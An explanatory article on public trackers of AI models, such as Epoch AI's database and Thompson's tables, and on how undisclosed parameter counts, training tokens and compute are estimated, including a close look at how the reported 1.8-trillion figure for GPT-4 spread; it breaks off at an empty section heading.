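# Public trackers of AI models and datasets: how undisclosed sizes are estimated and how far forecasts can rely on them

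## Parameters, tokens and training compute

A public tracker of AI models is a regularly updated table or database that lists models by release date, along with their size, the amount of training data and the computation used to train them. Developers disclose some of these figures, and outsiders estimate others from indirect evidence such as prices, chip counts or test scores. Estimates have become more common since about 2023, when leading developers began to withhold the numbers, and people now use these estimates to forecast the course of AI. Most of the figures concern parameters, tokens or training compute, and one short formula relates all three.

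A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside that function, and training sets their values. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, so outsiders can count them.

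Tokens are the pieces that software cuts text into, often words or parts of words. Training datasets are measured in tokens. Training compute depends on how many tokens the model processes, including repeats, so a model trained twice on the same trillion tokens has processed two trillion.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training is everything after that. It includes training on sample instructions and answers, adjustment to human preferences and, in recent models, a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes responses like its high-scoring ones more likely.

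Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. The totals are so large that writers use powers of ten, such as 10²⁵ (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).

### Six operations per parameter per token

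Nearly all the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. These two operations mean that the forward pass, which ends in a prediction, takes about two FLOP per parameter.

Training then compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and works backward through the layers to find out how to change each parameter. This backward pass needs two calculations where the forward pass needed one. The software computes how the error depends on the parameter itself, and also how it depends on the number that came in, because the layers further back need that result for their own adjustments. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass, which adds four FLOP and brings the total to six:

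training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out this count at OpenAI. A few months later *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, applied it in an appendix: 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. For Llama 3.1 405B, with its 15.6 trillion pretraining tokens, the sum is

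6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta also reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining. It may well have used the same formula, so the match is only limited evidence that the estimate is accurate.

Among other things, the rule leaves out part of the compute used by attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, because this part grows with the length of the text and not with the number of parameters. In the formula that Kaplan and colleagues give for a standard design, the omitted compute, as a fraction of the rule's estimate, is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token between layers). A context as long as the model is wide therefore adds a twelfth, or about 8 percent. Some models now handle contexts of a million tokens, at which ordinary attention would use far more compute than the rest of the model.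 *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a compressed form of attention meant to avoid this.

Researchers also differ on whether to count the embedding table, which converts each token into numbers at the start. Kaplan and colleagues excluded it, while the later Chinchilla study from DeepMind counted all parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this mismatch. The choice matters for small models but hardly at all for the largest.

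Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than pretraining because the model must first generate the text it trains on. Generation takes a forward pass of two FLOP per parameter per token, and training on the text takes the usual six. The total is therefore about eight, according to the accounting in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), or ten if a second copy of the model also evaluates the text as a reference. An estimate based only on pretraining tokens omits this compute, and falls further below the true total as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

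### Total and active parameters

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design instead. In each layer, this design replaces one large block of parameters with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Such a model has two sizes, its total parameters and its active parameters, which are the ones used for each token.

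DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an extreme case, with 1.6 trillion parameters in total and 49 billion active. The developer's report gives enough detail to see where both numbers come from. Each of the 61 layers has 384 experts, from which the router picks six for each token, plus one shared expert that always runs. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, or about 66 million parameters, so the 385 experts in each of the 61 layers total roughly 1.55 trillion. The seven that run in each layer total 28 billion across the model. Attention and the other parts that every token passes through account for most of the remaining 21 billion active parameters.

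Since an idle expert performs no multiplications, the formula takes active parameters. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using the total parameter count by mistake would give about 3.2 × 10²⁶, which is 33 times too high. V4-Pro would then appear to have used eight times the pretraining compute of Llama 3.1 405B, when the correct figure is about a quarter. Counting only active parameters is a long-settled convention. The GPT-3 paper already had a column for the fraction of parameters active per token, and *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses 13 billion rather than 400 billion for a mixture-of-experts model called Trinity Large. For undisclosed models, however, it is often unclear whether a rumoured size is the total or the active parameter count.

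Lately even the active count can be ambiguous. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes DeepSeek's next model, which has 552 billion parameters in its main network and uses 8 billion per token while processing a user's input, but 16 billion while writing its answer. The report says the model activates a quarter as many parameters as V4-Pro, but 8 billion is about a sixth of V4-Pro's 49 billion and 16 billion is about a third. The midpoint, 12 billion, does give about a quarter. The larger figure is the sensible one for training compute, because the model makes a prediction at every position during pretraining, so every token has to go through all the layers. With 45 trillion training tokens, that gives about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

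### Why errors come as factors

An error of 10²⁴ FLOP is small in an estimate for Llama 3.1 405B but three times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, so absolute differences are of little use here. Percentage errors are lopsided. An estimate of half the true value is 50 percent too low, while an estimate of double is 100 percent too high. An estimate can't be more than 100 percent too low, but there is no limit to how far it can be too high.

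A factor error, the number of times by which an estimate is too high or too low, avoids both problems. If the true value is 400 billion, estimates of 200 billion and 800 billion are both off by a factor of 2. Thompson (2026) maintains a table of more than 800 language models, in which an entry of 2 trillion parameters stands for a range of roughly 1 to 3 trillion. That range is plus or minus 1 trillion, whereas a factor of 2 either way would give a range of 1 to 4 trillion.

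Expressing errors as factors also suits the compute formula, which multiplies parameters by tokens. If someone's guess for a model's active parameters is two times too high and their guess for its training tokens is three times too high, the compute estimate is six times too high. If the token guess is three times too low instead, the errors partly cancel and the compute estimate is too low by a factor of 1.5. If the two errors are independent and their typical sizes are factors of 2 and 3, the compute estimate is typically off by a factor of about 3.7.

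Charts of model size and compute use a logarithmic scale for the same reason. Each step up the axis multiplies by ten, so a factor of 2 covers the same distance anywhere on the chart, and GPT-3 can share a page with models that took a thousand times more compute to train. The scale also makes large errors look small. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for the research organisation's model database, gives each entry a 90 percent range based on the strength of the evidence: a factor of 3 either way for the best-supported entries, 10 for the middle grade and 31 for the most speculative. The range for a speculative entry spans about three steps of the axis. Confusing total with active parameters in V4-Pro would produce an error slightly larger than a factor of 31, just outside even that range.

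### The end of routine disclosure

For a few years, these figures did not have to be estimated for most leading models. In 2020, OpenAI published the parameters, tokens and compute for eight sizes of GPT-3. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) could still list the same three quantities in a table for GPT-3 and for Google and DeepMind's LaMDA, Gopher and Chinchilla. The table also shows why one quantity is not enough to compare models. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla has 70 billion, but Chinchilla trained on about four times as many tokens, so the two used nearly the same training compute (5.5 × 10²³ and 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP).

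The break with earlier disclosure came in March 2023, when OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no model size, hardware, training compute or account of how the dataset was built, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded in an interview that safety was not yet as strong a reason as competition, as quoted by Mollman (2023) in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*. Mollman adds a possible motive that OpenAI did not mention, legal liability for copyrighted training data. In February, Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, had also told staff to hold off sharing their work with outsiders, according to a Washington Post story excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*.

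Disclosure has since fluctuated. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Some of the drop may be due to the new indicators and companies in the 2025 index. Those changes do not easily explain individual cases such as AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but withheld it in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

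Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that no longer publish parameter counts or dataset sizes for some of their most resource-intensive models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks this probably understates the real growth, because the models most likely to have raised the figure are missing from the data.

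Outsiders want the figures mainly because a test score alone doesn't show why a model is better. Its developer may have used more compute, or may have got more out of the same compute through better data, a better architecture or a better training procedure. Extra compute requires money, chips and power, so its growth has limits that outsiders can study. Better methods spread to competitors and make existing abilities cheaper to achieve.

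DeepSeek's two models are a useful example because the company published the inputs for both. By the company's own tests, the V4.1-Flash base model is comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and 5 to 10 percent better on held-out evaluations. By the rule, it needed 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 9.7 × 10²⁴, so the newer methods and data produced at least the same result with 2.2 times less compute. If DeepSeek had kept V4-Pro's figures secret and outsiders had estimated that model's compute three times too high, the limit of Epoch AI's most confident grade, the apparent saving would have been a factor of 6.7. The extra saving would have been mistaken for progress in methods.

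## What the public trackers record and what they leave blank

Anyone can repeat the comparison between DeepSeek's two models, but most comparisons involve at least one model whose developer published less. People who need the missing numbers usually take them from one of two trackers. Epoch AI keeps the larger one, and Alan D. Thompson, who runs the consultancy Life Architect, keeps the other. Several better-known publications get their figures from Epoch AI.

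### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI's database covers models from 1950 onward. It had 3,731 entries when counted for *Records*, the part of Epoch AI's documentation that defines each field. Anyone can download the data as a spreadsheet and reuse it with credit, and Epoch AI says it updates the file daily (*Data on AI Models*, 2025).

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets three conditions for entry. Reliable documentation must show that the model exists and matters to machine learning, the model must learn from data, and someone must have trained it. The database therefore includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first machines that learned, but leaves out an influential early work on the same subject that was purely theoretical. When a developer releases several sizes of a model, Epoch prefers the one that used the most compute, so the database does not list every model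 people can use.

Epoch runs an automated search for new models every week, and its staff add others by hand. It aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and thin for the early decades. Only 215 of the 3,545 models in the database in June 2026 dated from before 2010.

Epoch marks some models in its database as notable. A model can qualify through more than 5,000 citations, a million monthly users, historical significance or state-of-the-art performance, which Epoch normally wants shown on a recognised benchmark, such as one with at least 100 citations. It can also qualify if its training compute cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Staff can also add models at their discretion.

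Two other categories depend on training compute alone. Frontier models were in the top ten by training compute when they were released, so the threshold rises as models grow. Large-scale models used more than 10²³ FLOP, a fixed threshold that GPT-3 had already exceeded in 2020. A model with no compute figure is hard to place in either category, though Epoch separately flags models that may have exceeded 10²³ FLOP.

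These definitions have changed over time, and Epoch AI's pages don't all agree on them. The main database page puts the citation threshold for notable models at 1,000 instead of 5,000. The field definitions still describe frontier models as the top five, as the main page did in January 2025. The main page now uses a wider rule that admits models with less compute, so studies of frontier models based on the older and current lists may not match.

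Each entry has more than 30 fields. Epoch illustrates them with Llama 2-70B, an open-weight Meta model that is among the best documented. The table shows some of the values for Llama 2-70B and, for each field shown, the share of all entries that have a value.

| Field | Llama 2-70B | Entries with a value |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | 18 July 2023 | almost 100% |
| Parameters | 70 billion | 64% |
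| Training compute | 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 38% |
| Type of chip | Nvidia A100, 80 GB | 32% |
| Number of chips | 1,000 | 23% |
| Passes over the training data | 1 | 22% |
| Training time | 1,728 hours | 15% |
| Compute cost (2023 dollars) | $1.1 million | 6% |
| Chip utilization | 42% | 2% |

Free-text notes record the reasoning behind the numbers. To estimate Llama 2-70B's compute, Epoch multiplies the 1.72 million chip-hours that Meta reported by the chip's top speed, 312 trillion FLOP per second, and by an assumed utilization of 40 percent, the share of top speed that the chips achieve in practice. This gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. A second estimate in the note, based on the rule of six operations per parameter per token, is 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The recorded figure is about halfway between the two.

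Epoch almost certainly calculated the 0.4192 in the utilization field from its own compute figure. Dividing that figure, 8.1 × 10²³ operations, by the number of operations the chips could have done at top speed in those hours gives exactly 0.4192. Multiplying hours, speed and utilization therefore can't check the compute figure, because it only gives the same number back.

### The confidence labels

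Epoch AI labels its estimates Confident, Likely or Speculative, which correspond to ranges of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way, respectively. According to its *Changelog*, these have been 90 percent intervals since June 2024. If the labels are accurate, about one true value in ten lies outside its range.

Epoch AI's confidence label depends on how much the weakest assumption could change the compute estimate. If a developer's technical paper says it trained a model on 30,000 chips of a known type for 45 days, Epoch labels the estimate Confident. If the number of chips comes from an engineer's remark on a podcast, the arithmetic is the same but the label drops to Likely. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, is also Likely. Its developers reported using one chip for one week but didn't give the number format or say whether they used the chip's faster circuits, and those details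 could change the estimate by a factor of 4. The estimate for GPT-4 is Speculative because Epoch relied on secondhand reports of its hardware and training time.

A single confidence label covers a model's compute, parameters and dataset size, and it reflects the least certain of the three. Readers can't tell from the label alone which number that is. For example, an open-weight model can be labelled Speculative because its compute is a guess, even though anyone can count its parameters.

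The labels are also coarse for well-documented models. Llama 2-70B is labeled Confident, which means a range from 2.7 × 10²³ to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the two calculations in its note differ by only 9 percent. A simulation that gave every Confident entry an error of up to a factor of 3 would overstate the uncertainty about models like this one.

### Thompson's tables

Thompson's *Models Table* has columns for total parameters, training tokens, the ratio of tokens to parameters, scores on four benchmarks, month of announcement and availability. In the availability column, a green symbol means the public can use the model, yellow means the developer has only demonstrated it, and red means the developer has never released it.

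The table also includes Thompson's own ALScore, described as a "quick and dirty" rating of a model's power. The formula multiplies parameters by tokens (both in billions), takes the square root and divides by 300. Llama 2-70B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, scores 1.2. The formula resembles the one for compute but uses total rather than active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 24 and Llama 3.1 405B scores 8, even though V4-Pro used about a quarter as much pretraining compute. The ALScore may well rank the two models' power correctly, but it can't be used as a compute figure.

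Figures in italics are Thompson's estimates, and figures in ordinary type come from the developer or another public record. The convention goes back at least to *What's in my AI?* (Thompson, 2022), which has a table of dataset sizes with disclosed figures in bold and inferred ones in italics. It works well on the page, but a CSV file can't store italics. In an exported CSV, Thompson's estimate of 3 trillion for GPT-5.5 looks as reliable as DeepSeek's own figure of 1.6 trillion for V4-Pro.

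Each italic figure is the centre of a wide range ("2T" means roughly 1 to 3 trillion), so the entries for closed models cluster on round numbers. In June 2026 the table listed GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 all at 3 trillion parameters, and every Claude Opus model from 4.1 to 4.8 at 5 trillion. The repeated figures are not separate findings. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described GPT-5.5 as a new base model with its own pretraining, so its size could easily have changed. Small differences are no more informative, since the ranges for Claude Opus 4, listed at 6 trillion, and Opus 4.1, listed at 5 trillion, overlap almost completely.

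Revisions can be much larger than the stated range. Thompson's table listed GPT-5.1 at 300 billion parameters around the end of 2025 and at 3 trillion by June 2026. If the range is half the estimate either way, as for "2T", the first figure means 150 to 450 billion and the second 1.5 to 4.5 trillion. These ranges don't overlap, so the model's true size must be far outside at least one of them.

Thompson keeps several of the most useful fields for paying customers. *Models Table Pro (Institutional subscription)* includes training compute, hardware, cost and energy use, and separate confidence grades for total parameters, active parameters and tokens. The public table has none of these fields, and it doesn't list active parameters. Readers of the free version therefore can't tell a well-supported estimate from a weak one, and often can't work out a mixture-of-experts model's compute. The paid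 version's licence disclaims any warranty of accuracy.

Outsiders can't check all of Thompson's evidence either. Thompson publishes a general account of the method and more detailed papers on some models, but also describes private channels with several labs, which in some cases directly shape an entry. This inside information could make those entries better than any outside estimate, but readers can judge them only by Thompson's record of past estimates. For an Epoch figure, they can usually read the note and redo the calculation.

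The *Datasets Table*, a companion to the Models Table, covers training data. Some entries, such as FineWeb and Dolma, are open datasets that anyone can download and count. Others, such as the "GPT-5 dataset", are reconstructions. OpenAI has never published a list of what that dataset contains.

The two trackers also count tokens differently. Thompson counts every token processed in training, including repeated passes and fine-tuning. Epoch counts each example once, as Our World in Data (2026) explains in its notes on the same data. If a developer makes four passes over 1 trillion tokens, Thompson records 4 trillion and Epoch records 1 trillion. The compute formula uses the larger number, so someone who used Epoch's dataset size alone would get an estimate four times too low. Epoch has a field for the number of passes, but it is empty for 78 percent of entries.

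### How the trackers depend on one another

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* is probably the easiest way to view this information. It charts compute, parameters and training data, and readers can colour the models by developer, country or openness. Its most useful addition is a version that separates compute figures reported by developers from those estimated by Epoch AI. All the data comes from Epoch, and Our World in Data last retrieved it on 26 November 2026.

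Stanford's annual AI Index also takes its data on notable models from Epoch. According to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), the 2025 edition put the doubling time for language models' datasets at eight months and for the power needed for training at about a year. Our World in Data reports that training compute has grown 4.3-fold a year since 2010, or doubled about every 5.7 months. The two compute figures, roughly five months and 5.7 months, are close, but they come from the same database, so one can't confirm the other.

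Two other sources mainly help people find models and check basic facts about them. Ecosystem Graphs, a project at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, maps how datasets, models and applications build on one another. Hugging Face is a website where developers upload open-weight models, so a tracker can get the number of parameters from the files. Neither source can provide a model's size if the developer keeps the size secret.

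Papers With Code, once another important source, linked papers to their software and ranked models on more than 1,500 leaderboards. The site shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera, an online-course company, though its data remains public. Hugging Face has since added a page of trending papers. In 2026, *Reviving Papers with Code*, a post by nielz_r of Hugging Face's open-source team, announced a new version of the site. AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and the site's creator checks the results by hand. When announced, it covered only selected high-impact papers.

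Epoch AI still lists Papers With Code among its sources. In *Acknowledgements*, Owen and Rahman thank it, Ecosystem Graphs, Hugging Face, Thompson's Models Table and several smaller directories for models that Epoch found there. Because Epoch uses these lists to find models, a model missing from one list is more likely to be missing from the others. The acknowledgement doesn't imply that Epoch also copies Thompson's estimates.

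Thompson in turn cites an estimate by Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, who put OpenAI's o1 at around 200 billion parameters, as an external check on the same figure in the Models Table. The agreement is stronger evidence if the two estimates relied on different sources. If both started from OpenAI's prices or from the same rumour, they could easily share the same error.

### A closed model in the same trackers

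OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and outsiders can fill in far fewer of its fields than they can for Llama 2-70B. Epoch AI does estimate GPT-6 Astra's compute, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Our World in Data, which is the highest in the database and about 25 times the pretraining compute of Llama 3.1 405B. If an estimate of this size were labeled Speculative, its range would run from 3 × 10²⁵ to 2.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with the low end below the pretraining compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

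Thompson's page on the model, *GPT-6*, has fields for parameters, tokens and total training time, all three marked as available to institutional clients. The public information is mostly dates. Thompson puts the start of training at around January 2026 and the end of pretraining at around July. Reinforcement learning paused on 14 August and resumed on 28 August, and the model was released on 3 September. Readers can't use the rule of six to test Epoch's compute estimate, because the parameter and token counts it needs are behind the paywall.

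The public evidence about hardware is thin and easy to misread. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports a post by Nvidia's chief executive saying that OpenAI had trained the model on "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". The article's text calls these server racks, but a rack of that type holds 72 chips, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million. The headline gives the figure as 100,000 chips, and Brockman also spoke of OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 chips. A tracker that took "racks" literally would overestimate the number of chips by a factor of 72.

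### What a release date leaves out

Trackers sort models by date, and forecasters use those dates to draw trend lines, so it matters which event each date marks. Epoch AI's date field can hold the date of publication, announcement or release. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 and released it on 9 July, and either date would fit the definition. If Epoch knows only the month, it enters the 15th, and if it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. Thompson's table lists the month in which each model was announced.

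Even a precise release date may not apply to everyone. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that it was offering the model first to a limited set of organisations and that ordinary subscribers would get access over the following days.

The bigger problem is the delay between training and release. According to Thompson's timeline, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. At a growth rate of 4.3-fold a year, compute on the trend line rises about 2.3-fold in that time, so GPT-4 looks less far ahead of the trend when plotted by release date than by the end of training. The delay also varies between models. GPT-5.5 finished training in March 2026 and came out on 23 April, less than two months later.

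A company can use a model before releasing it. On 1 August 2026, a month before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI announced mathematical results from an internal version of it. The trackers have no entry for that version. Thompson's red symbol marks models that a developer has described but never released, and Epoch can include an unreleased model if reliable documentation exists. Neither tracker can list a model that a company uses privately and never mentions. The newest models listed may therefore be much less capable than the best models that exist.

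### The missing compute figures

On 2 December 2026, Our World in Data counted 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database. About half, including many of the newest leading models, have no compute figure, reported or estimated.

The blanks are easy to overlook because Epoch's interactive chart omits models without a compute figure. The seven models with the highest compute estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic may be missing from that group because it trains its models with less compute, or because Epoch has no estimates for its largest models. Gaps concentrated among the leading models can also distort a trend fitted to the rest.

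Thompson's table has fewer such gaps for parameters, and lists even Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 10 trillion. For a rough calculation, a guess with a wide range is more useful than a blank. But unlike a blank, a single round number can mislead readers into thinking the size is known, especially when the free table doesn't show them a confidence grade.

The Our World in Data article *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) argues that AI companies should have to fill the gaps themselves by publishing the training compute of their models. It cites recent promises of openness from the heads of the two leading companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of wanting to "be extremely transparent", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Training compute would be an easy place to start, since the companies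 already have the number and need no new reporting system.

Their main reason is the need to distinguish progress due to more compute from progress due to better methods. They compare the problem to the Industrial Revolution, when anyone guessing how far growth would go would have needed to know whether output was rising because people worked longer hours, which had a limit, or because machines were improving, which had no obvious limit. If better methods now account for most AI progress, governments would have less time to react.

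Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, adds a timeline of the leading models. None of them has a compute figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year has even a rough estimate, though GPT-6 Astra does. Ritchie argues that companies could publish their compute figures the same day, because regulations already require them to track this.

One practical objection is that "training compute" has no settled meaning. Kevin Lacker commented on Ritchie's article that companies would count it in different ways and that an operation on an old chip isn't worth the same as one on a new chip. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* raises the harder case of a company that uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one. It is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

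The total could vary a great deal depending on what a company counted, so the company would have to say whether it included pretraining, reinforcement learning, and any text generated by other models. A short explanation published with the number could cover this, so the ambiguity is hardly a reason to withhold it. Outsiders could adjust a figure if they knew how it was defined, but for most of the newest leading models they currently have no figure.

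## What developers publish, report by law or let slip

A developer knows how large its own models are, so its statements should be the best evidence outsiders can get. But trackers also use figures from suppliers, journalists and competitors, and a number alone doesn't show how its source learned it. How far such a figure can be trusted depends mainly on whether the source was in a position to know it and whether anyone else can check it.

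When a model's weights can be downloaded, anyone can count its parameters without relying on the developer. Despite its name, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, according to Thompson. But the weights don't show how many tokens the model processed in training, so its training compute still depends on the developer's figure or an estimate.

A technical report is nearly as good. People who worked on the model write it, and they usually give total and active parameters separately. The main danger is that readers misread it. When Microsoft announced two models in June 2026, Willison (2026) at first mistook their active parameter counts for the totals, then published a correction. The technical paper for the larger model, MAI-Thinking-1, gives 1 trillion parameters in total and 35 billion active. A tracker that copied the first version of Willison's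 post would have listed the model at about 3.5% of its actual size.

An executive can also know the size of the company's model, but tends to give one round number without defining it. Elon Musk said xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4 each have 3 trillion parameters, which let Thompson record a total for each model but not the number of active parameters.

Executives are less reliable when they compare their models with someone else's. Epoch AI's entry for Grok-3 in *Compute-intensive models* draws partly on a statement by xAI that Grok 2 used more training compute than GPT-4, which the entry puts at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, so xAI was probably comparing its own known figure with an outside estimate.

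A press leak may come from someone who knows the answer, but readers usually can't tell who the source was or what they saw. A rival's remark is even weaker evidence, because the rival has no direct access and may benefit from the number they give. A detailed leak can still be more useful than a vague remark from the developer's own executive. The best-known size estimate, for GPT-4, comes from a leak.

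### GPT-4 and the figure of 1.8 trillion

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* said OpenAI planned to share further details of the model's design with outside parties, who would advise the company on how to weigh competition and safety against scientific openness. Some outsiders may therefore have learned the model's size legitimately.

Within days of GPT-4's release in March 2023, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) stated as fact that the model had 1 trillion parameters. The article drew on eight people familiar with the dispute between OpenAI's founders but gave no specific source for the model's size. OpenAI declined to comment.

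In June, George Hotz, the founder of the driver-assistance company Comma.ai, gave a different account of GPT-4 on *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. He said he knew only "some rough numbers on the weights" and less about the training. When one of the hosts suggested a trillion parameters, Hotz replied that the model had "220 billion in each head" and was an eight-way mixture. In their notes, the hosts asked listeners not to obsess over this part of the conversation because it was mostly rumour.

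People soon quoted GPT-4's size as 1.76 trillion parameters, which is eight times 220 billion, though Hotz had not given a total in the exchange. The multiplication is also correct only if the eight parts share no parameters, and in most mixture-of-experts models they share many. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, has under 50 billion parameters, although its name suggests 56 billion.

Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the machine-learning software PyTorch, responded to Hotz's claim with "i might have heard the same". He guessed that people were passing the information around but didn't want to say it aloud. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) treated this as a sign that the rumour was credible. It could equally mean that both men had heard the same rumour.

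The research firm SemiAnalysis published the fullest account on 10 July. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources", without naming any. They put the architecture details behind a paywall, but these spread on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin within a day. According to The Decoder's summary of the details, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each. The summary also included that two experts processed each token and that OpenAI had trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens.

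The Decoder wrote that this confirmed most of what Hotz and others had said. The totals agree, since 16 experts of 111 billion parameters make 1.78 trillion, but Hotz had described eight parts and SemiAnalysis described sixteen. Hotz may have heard a garbled form of the same information, because sixteen experts working two at a time could be mistaken for eight parts of 222 billion, which is very close to his version. If so, the two accounts come from one leak and can't corroborate each other.

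The leaked details are at least plausible together. The rule of six gives 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 222 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens. Attention and the other parts that every token passes through would raise this toward Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵. But the secondhand reports behind Epoch's estimate could have come from the same people as the leak.

### Nvidia's apparent confirmation

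In March 2024 the number seemed to gain much stronger support. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the company's annual conference that OpenAI's latest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters, according to detailed notes by Chiang. AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2024) reported that the model was GPT-4. Jim Fan, an Nvidia researcher, then wrote of "GPT-4-1.8T parameters" on X. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) suggested that Fan might have confirmed the leak, but noted that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied it.

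Nvidia supplied OpenAI's chips, so its staff could have known the figure. However, it had been public for eight months, and Huang's arithmetic doesn't suggest that he had access to OpenAI's records. He said that training the model took several trillion tokens and 30 to 50 billion quadrillion operations, or 3 to 5 × 10²⁵. With 1.8 trillion parameters, the rule of six gives 2.8 to 4.6 trillion tokens. His numbers are therefore consistent only if the model uses every parameter for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. The token count is also at most about a third of the leaked one.

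Huang probably used a familiar public number to illustrate why customers would need bigger chips. The keynote is weak evidence that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, though it made the number seem much more credible.

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's total parameters, active parameters, number of experts or training tokens. The SemiAnalysis account may well be right, since it is detailed and nobody has produced a better one. But it rests on unnamed sources, and most of the later repetitions add nothing to it.

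### How other estimates came to depend on it

Thompson's tracker page on the model, *GPT-4*, lists 1.76 trillion parameters, but the footnote to that figure quotes Semafor's 1 trillion. The page also calls GPT-4 about 5.7 times bigger than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. That ratio matches 1 trillion, while 1.76 trillion would make GPT-4 about ten times bigger. Thompson evidently replaced the old number without updating its source or the ratio.

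By the end of 2024, analysts were using the figure as a starting point. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, stated without qualification that models grew from 175 billion parameters in GPT-3 to 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. Erdil used prices and speeds to estimate that GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model for much of 2024, was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or around 200 billion parameters. Erdil warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of 2.

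If GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters, as Semafor reported, an eighth would be 125 billion. The estimate for GPT-4o depends less directly on GPT-4's true size than this suggests, because Erdil also modelled what it would cost to run smaller versions of the supposed GPT-4 design. That calculation can give a reasonable size for GPT-4o even if the real GPT-4 was different. The article's main conclusion depends more on GPT-4's true size, since a fall from 1.8 trillion parameters to 200 billion is a factor of 9, while a fall from 1 trillion would be a factor of 5.

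The Decoder covered Erdil's article in *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* and was more careful about GPT-4, saying that it "reportedly" had 1.8 trillion parameters. People can easily drop that qualifier when they copy the number into a spreadsheet.

### The MEDEC paper

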